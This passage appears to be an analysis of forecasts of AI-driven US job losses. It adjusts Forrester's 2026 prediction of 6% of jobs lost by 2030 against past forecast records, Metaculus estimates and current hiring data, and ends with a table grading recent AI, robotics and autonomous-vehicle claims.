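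Forecasters disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. *Introducing LEAP* gives an average expert estimate of 23% for a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outperforms any software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks, and 28% for a slow one. Economists put a similar rapid scenario at 14%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Given forecasters' record of underestimating AI capability, the 23% and 14% estimates are probably too low. Even if the rapid scenario happens, the experts in the Institute's study expect annual GDP growth of about 4% and the loss of around 10 million US jobs to AI by 2050.

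### Adjusting a present forecast

Forrester's latest jobs forecast, *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* (13 January 2026), follows similar ones from the firm and puts the loss at 6% of US jobs, or 10.4 million, by 2030. Forrester called this "modest", although the United States lost fewer jobs, about 8.7 million, in the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. In the subheading, 6% of jobs "will" go, but the text below uses "could" and describes the figure as 6% of job *losses*, a different quantity. Forrester seems to have meant 6% of jobs, since 10.4 million is 6% of about 173 million, roughly the number of US jobs that official projections imply for 2030.

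This is a research firm's deployment forecast, and Forrester has returned to nearly the same number several times.

| Made | Forecast for US jobs | Due |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Net loss of 7% | 2025 |
| 2016 | Net loss of 6% | 2021 |
| About 2022 | 7% lost (11 million), mostly offset by new jobs | 2032 |
| 2023 | 1.5% lost (2.4 million), to generative AI only | 2030 |
| 2026 | 6% lost (10.4 million) | 2030 |

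Forrester's *Automation Will Take 11 Million US Jobs By 2032*, in the third row, forecast that new jobs would reduce the loss to under 1.5 million. If new jobs offset the last row's 10.4 million in the same proportion, the net loss would be about 1.3 million, too small to distinguish from normal changes in employment. The adjustment therefore treats the last row's forecast as a net loss of 6%, the only reading that can be checked.

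Four old claims match closely: Gartner's one in three, Forrester's 7% and 6%, and Jenkins's 20% of financial-services staff. All four were wrong. That does not make the chance of a fifth success zero, and a common way to allow for a small sample is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

$$\frac{0 + 1}{4 + 2} \approx 17\%$$

Two of the four forecasts came from Forrester, and all four rested on similar beliefs about technology, so they may amount to only two independent tests. The same formula would then give 25%.

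The hiring gap for young Americans in jobs exposed to AI is equivalent to about 0.6% of US employment, and it has built up over roughly four years. If losses continued at that pace for another four years, they would reach 1.2% by the end of 2030. If the pace tripled, they would reach 2.4%. Reaching the forecast 6% would require nine times the pace so far. This measure leaves out older workers and includes some young people whose prospects suffered for reasons other than AI.

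Metaculus forecasters, who have no advice to sell, give a median forecast in the *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* that total US employment will be 0.5% lower by 2030 and 4% lower by 2035. For software developers alone, they expect a fall of 6.7% by 2030, with a range from a 22% fall to a 5% rise. Forrester's percentage therefore looks reasonable for one of the most exposed occupations, but Forrester applied it to the whole workforce.

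Adjusting the date gives a similar answer. Hinton's timeline was too short by about a factor of three. If Forrester's five-year forecast is off by the same factor, the 6% loss would come in about 2040 instead of 2030.

The record of AI capability forecasts is a reason to expect larger job losses. Experts who were wrong by decades on mathematics might also be too slow about office work. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reported that both groups had, over nine months, raised their expectations of AI's impact. A sensible adjusted forecast is a net loss of 1 to 3% of US jobs by the end of 2030, with about a one in ten chance of a loss of 6% or more. That chance is below the 17% from past claims because a 6% loss would require a pace far above the present one. It would be lower still if capability forecasts had not been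 so far behind actual progress.

One way to grade Forrester's forecast is to compare total US employment in December 2030 with the 173 million in the official projections. If employment is at least 10 million lower, the forecast came true. If a recession began in the previous two years, the test should wait until it ends, because a recession could cause the same shortfall without AI.

The table lists the main claims made since 2023, which don't count towards the totals for 2014 to 2019. It marks estimates as missed if they were too low by more than the usual margin.

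| Source | Date made | Claim | Date due | Outcome so far | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | 2023 | 69 million jobs created, 83 million lost | 2027 | No count of either | Too vague to score |
| McKinsey | 2023 | Up to 30% of US working hours automated | 2030 | No measure | Too vague to score |
| Goldman Sachs | 2024 | 250,000 humanoids shipped in the year | 2030 | 13,000–18,000 in 2025 | Not yet due |
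| AI Digest survey | 2024–25 | 40% on FrontierMath | 2025 | 40.7% | Met |
| AI Digest survey | 2024–25 | $16 billion annualised revenue for three AI companies | 2025 | $30.4 billion; ratio 1.9 | Missed |
| World Economic Forum | 2025 | 170 million jobs created, 92 million lost | 2030 | No count of either | Too vague to score |
| Tesla (Musk) | 2025 | Several thousand Optimus robots built, doing useful work | 2025 | No material use in factories by January 2026 | Missed |
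| Amodei | 2025 | Half of entry-level office jobs could go | 2026–30 | Weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs | Too vague to score |
| Tesla (Musk) | 2025 | Ride service reaches half the US population | 2025 | Areas with about 3% of it | Missed |
| Tesla (Musk) | 2025 | Hundreds of thousands of self-driving Teslas | End of 2026 | Dozens of driverless cars in each city counted | Not yet due |
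| Bank of America | 2025 | A million humanoids shipped in the year | 2030 | 13,000–18,000 in 2025 | Not yet due |
| Todd | 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath | End of 2026 | 94% by September; ratio 2.9 | Missed |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 2025 | 14% on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro | 2026 | At least 33%; ratio 2.4 or more | Missed |
| Waymo | 2026 | A million rides a week | End of 2026 | About half a million in November | Not yet due |
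| Waymo | 2026 | 20,000 cars | End of 2027 | About 4,500 in November 2026 | Not yet due |
| Forrester | 2026 | 6% of US jobs lost | 2030 | No net loss visible | Not yet due |
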